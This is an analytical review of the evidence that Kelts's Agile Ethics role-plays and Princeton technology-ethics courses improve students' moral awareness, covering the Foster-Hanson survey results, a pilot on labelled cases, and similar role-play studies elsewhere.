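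In *Reconciling Agile Development With AI Safety*, Kelts and Sharma (2023) argue that Agile is poorly suited to ethical decisions because information stays with individual developers, responsibility is diffuse, and pay and promotion depend on meeting narrow goals. They think the usual safeguards also work poorly with Agile. An impact assessment requires a known use, but an Agile product keeps changing. An audit requires documentation, which Agile teams avoid. Red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, tends to produce a quick patch when the design may need rethinking. They would reform Agile rather than abandon it, because it has real benefits and the industry won't give it up.

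On this view, Agile's faults are a reason to use it in a role-play. Many of the students will work in Agile teams, and the exercise lets them experience how narrow incentives and missing information affect their own decisions. This is a good answer to the objection that Kelts has mistaken Agile for a method of ethical inquiry.

It is less convincing about the exercise itself, where a player who thinks the product should not exist must still choose between the options in the script. The course that Foster-Hanson and colleagues studied assigned reading on how organisations create ethical "blind spots", which gave students some critical distance from Agile. A single workshop may not leave time for such reading.

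The April 2024 session at Fordham, for professionals, tested whether people could follow responsible innovation frameworks under these conditions. Developers who follow such frameworks are meant to anticipate harms, include the views of colleagues and affected people, and reflect on their own assumptions. In Kelts and Sharma's account, the phone company's team had to decide whether to move training data off customers' phones, and what to do about health data once women were using the assistant to track their periods. Later in the role-play, a major country passed a "right to be forgotten" law, and the team had to work out how to retrain the model. Players struggled to anticipate, include or reflect when the sprints moved quickly and other people made decisions without them.

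Kelts and Sharma hoped that the unfamiliar jobs would make people ask each other for information. A lawyer playing an engineer, for example, was supposed to draw out the legal problem with questions instead of announcing the answer. Some participants who deferred to the experts regretted their silence when harms appeared in later sprints. In 2023 the pair proposed that every Agile team should have an "ethics owner" who watches the bigger picture, but colleagues could easily defer to that person too, as they would to a review board.

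Players also learned of harms almost immediately and could see which decision had caused them. In a company, reports of harm may arrive late and in fragments, so the session was easier than real work in this respect. Kelts and Sharma suggested that future simulations delay the reports and make players deal with the consequences.

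## What evidence is there that the teaching works?

The best evidence is a survey of students at the end of one of Kelts's courses in spring 2023. They saw more ethical problems in descriptions of new technologies than students who had not taken the course. But the survey can't show that the course caused the difference, and the role-plays were only one part of the course.

### The pilot on labelled cases

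The earliest result comes from a pilot that tested the kind of case study Kelts wanted to replace, rather than the role-plays. Narayanan and Kelts report in the grant application on Princeton University's website that a psychology department team gave some people a scenario about a technology that spelled out the ethical concerns, and gave others one that didn't. A morally labelled case about facial recognition software, for example, might warn that the software often misidentifies people with darker skin, while an unlabelled one would only describe the product.

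The team used two measures of how well equipped people felt to make moral choices in future. Narayanan and Kelts say that people given labelled cases "may develop a false confidence", because when they saw unlabelled cases they were no more sensitive to the dangers than anyone else. But the application omits the sample size, the effect size and any description of the participants, so readers can't judge how strong the result was.

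The psychologists had also designed a broader measure of moral awareness for the programme. It covered how able people felt to handle unknown circumstances, how much they thought they needed accurate information, and how sensitive they were to other people's concerns. A student could therefore do better on part of it by becoming less confident. Narayanan and Kelts wanted the role-plays to teach this humility. They hoped students would moderate their confidence, consult the people a product affects, gather more information, and resist pressure from their organisation. They called the early results promising and expected a complete study that summer.

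### The survey of Kelts's students

In November 2024 Kelts gave a talk at Princeton on "preliminary evidence" that simulations improve ethical decision-making. Princeton's announcement described the study as "very preliminary" and gave no results. Kelts also co-wrote what is probably the same study, which Foster-Hanson and colleagues presented at a conference in June 2025. Google funded the research.

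The paper doesn't name the course, but it is almost certainly Tech/Ethics, which used the Agile Ethics role-plays that spring. Of the 132 students enrolled, 67 completed the end-of-semester survey. Foster-Hanson and colleagues compared them with 315 undergraduates at the same university who had similar majors and backgrounds.

Each student read four scenarios and imagined developing the product in each. The two that mentioned ethical concerns came last, so that they wouldn't alert students to problems in the first two. For the same reason, the direct questions about ethics came only after the second and fourth scenarios. Students rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with three statements, including that the situation had very important ethical aspects.

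The students who had taken the course scored higher on moral awareness than the comparison group and differed from it in several other ways. All the differences in this table were statistically significant.

| Average rating | Took the course | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Moral awareness | 5.77 | 5.20 |
| Would rely on deliberation | 5.82 | 5.43 |
| Would rely on intuition | 3.54 | 4.05 |
| Consequences are predictable | 3.49 | 4.10 |
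| Would seek more information | 6.13 | 5.72 |
| Would seek diverse perspectives | 5.92 | 5.51 |
| Would consider the organisation's goals | 4.74 | 5.13 |
| Would consider society's goals | 5.72 | 5.36 |

This is close to what Narayanan and Kelts hoped for, except that the two groups were equally confident in their ability to make the decisions. The course also made no difference to how much students would consider the goals of a product's users.

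The survey couldn't test the pilot's main claim. False confidence would do harm when students went from labelled cases to unlabelled ones, but every student in the survey read the unlabelled cases first. The finding that labelled cases didn't make students more confident than unlabelled ones therefore doesn't contradict the pilot.

Unlabelled cases matter most to Kelts's argument for role-plays. Foster-Hanson and colleagues predicted that the gap in moral awareness between the two groups would depend on whether the case was labelled, but they found no sign that it did. In their discussion they go further and report no significant difference between the groups on unlabelled cases. They suggest the sample may have been too small, or one course may not be enough for students with little experience of the world.

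That conclusion seems harsher than their numbers require. A gap that doesn't depend on the type of case could well be present in both types, and they report no separate test of the unlabelled cases. Still, the results don't suggest that the course made students especially good at noticing what a description leaves out.

The students' own words may be better evidence, because asking whether they agree with a statement about ethics prompts them to think about it. Before any such question, the survey asked which factors developers should consider, and students who had taken the course were more likely to mention ethics, whether or not the case was labelled. However, the researchers counted references to ethics, morals, justice, fairness, equality, bias and racism, words that any student would pick up in a semester of technology ethics. A student who wrote that hackers might steal the data would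 have identified a real danger, but that answer apparently would not have counted.

It is also unclear how alert the students were before the course began. Foster-Hanson and colleagues planned to survey everyone at the start and end of the semester, but only 33 students from the course completed both surveys, so they compared the two groups only at the end. People who sign up for a course on technology ethics may already worry more about technology than other students. In the early surveys, the students in the course didn't differ significantly from the comparison group on general traits such as thinking style, except that they were less open-minded. This is only slightly reassuring, because with so few students, only a large difference would have shown up.

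Kelts's worry about an "affirmation illusion" applies here too. After a semester with him, students know that a good developer consults people with different perspectives, and they may say they would do so because it is the right answer. But the researchers promised that teaching staff wouldn't know who had taken part, which should have reduced the temptation to please them.

Even if the course did cause the differences, the role-plays may not have been responsible. Besides ethical theory and scandals, the students studied whistleblowers' stories and the psychology of moral awareness. Foster-Hanson and colleagues say they can't tell which part of the course mattered. They suggest comparing courses that weight each element differently.

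### Kelts's account of the results

In February 2025, a few months before the conference, Kelts told Pondering AI that his teaching had some effect on students' moral awareness. He said they also became warier of the institutions they would work in, and more confident that engineers mean well and can handle moral situations.

The paper supports the claim about awareness, with the reservations above, and the claim about wariness less directly. Students who had taken the course gave less weight to an organisation's goals, but the paper doesn't report whether they trusted organisations less.

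The claim about engineers is the hardest to reconcile with the paper. Compared with the other students, those who had taken the course thought developers put more weight on their own careers. Foster-Hanson and colleagues interpret this as greater pessimism about the industry. The two findings could both be true, since someone can care about promotion and still mean well, but the paper reports no increase in students' faith in engineers.

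Kelts was careful to tell the podcast that the students had taken a whole class that included role-plays. But later in the interview he cited his data as a reason to think role-plays could improve decisions in companies. The data can't establish that, because they come from a survey of undergraduates who also had a semester of lectures and reading.

### What students and professors say

Everyone quoted in Princeton's publications is enthusiastic, though only some were talking about the role-plays. Cathy Di, a computer science student who took part in the skin cancer role-play, told Schwarz that everyone was "super engaged" and that the exercise put students in a situation they could face in the real world. Korolova, who taught that course, said the role-plays make its ideas more tangible. Monroy-Hernández suspects that students will remember them better than a traditional lecture. Nobody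 seems to have checked this, though asking students a year later would be easy.

Students who have worked at technology companies can better judge whether the exercises are realistic. In the application on Princeton University's website, Narayanan and Kelts say that students at the first sessions, especially those who had interned at technology firms, found the role-plays helped them reflect on their experience and prepare for their careers. They don't quote any of these students, and they were applying for money at the time.

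Mikey Squires, another computer science student, told Schwarz he had learned a lot from Integrated Ethics in several classes. He said people building a product imagine all the good it will do and don't really think about unintended consequences. This is the lesson Kelts wants to teach, but Squires didn't say which exercises taught him this. Dall'Agnol remembered a precept as "really fun", but he meant the session on anonymizing data, which wasn't a role-play.

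Jeremiah Giordani, who took Ethics of Computing in 2023, told Princeton Alumni Weekly that the course had changed how he saw technology and that this would stay with him for a very long time. Kelts had only a small part in that course, so most of the credit probably belongs elsewhere.

These quotations come from the computer science department's own article and the alumni magazine, both of which are unlikely to quote students who were bored. Independent reporting on the role-plays is hard to find, even in the student newspaper.

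### Tests of similar role-plays

Other teachers have also found it hard to measure whether role-plays make students notice more. In 2017 and 2018, researchers ran an online simulation in five undergraduate computing and information science classes. Students played the team behind a health app and had to move it to a phone platform with stricter privacy rules. As in Kelts's role-plays, each student had a job with its own priorities. Fictional characters complicated the task by email, for example by proposing to share users' data with an insurance company.

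The researchers tested students before and after the simulation with three stories about app developers. For each story, students had to pick out the ethical issues from a list. They did so well the first time that the second test couldn't measure any improvement. The researchers concluded that the students were already skilled at identifying ethical issues in computing.

If that is true of students generally, Kelts is training a skill they already have. But students given a list that contains the right answers only have to recognise a problem, whereas he wants them to notice one that nobody has mentioned. His own survey had a similar but milder difficulty, because the comparison group's average of 5.20 out of 7 for moral awareness left limited room for a course to raise it.

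The same researchers later turned the simulation into a board game that fits into a single class, and surveyed students about it. Of the 224 who answered, about 65 per cent found it interesting, a similar share said it helped them think more about ethical issues, and 56 per cent found it relevant. The response was more mixed than in Princeton's publications, probably in part because the survey included students whom journalists wouldn't quote. Students in a course on programming mobile devices rated the game's relevance at 3.76 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.31 in a general introductory course. That supports Kelts's practice of tailoring exercises to each course, at least as a way to interest students.

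In *A Framework to Develop and Implement Role-Play Case Studies*, Hingle and Johri searched transcripts of a student role-play and the discussion afterwards for common themes. The 36 participants, in a course on technology and global society, took randomly assigned roles and discussed whether a fictional German bank should use an algorithm to decide who gets a loan. They spent three weeks on the case, including preparatory reading and a lecture.

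The researchers found that students considered the case from other people's perspectives as well as their own, and connected it to real lending. Every group discussed transparency. One student had trouble arguing for maximum profit because the other players kept making good points. Another could see for a moment why a colleague would put money before privacy, but still disagreed. Kelts also makes students defend positions they may not hold, and these comments suggest that this can make people consider a view without adopting it.

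The study can't show whether role-plays improve moral awareness, because it had no comparison group or pre-test and the students had already studied a list of ethical principles that included transparency. The case was also morally labelled, since its text warned about bias and discrimination. The method would suit Kelts's unlabelled scenarios better. For example, transcripts of TigerThrive sessions could show whether anyone foresees the biased predictions before the last sprint.

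Hingle and Johri did no long-term follow-up, and no study seems to have followed Kelts's students into jobs. The students Foster-Hanson and colleagues studied said they would put more weight on society's goals, but the researchers say they don't know whether the students will still do so as "employees with bills to pay".
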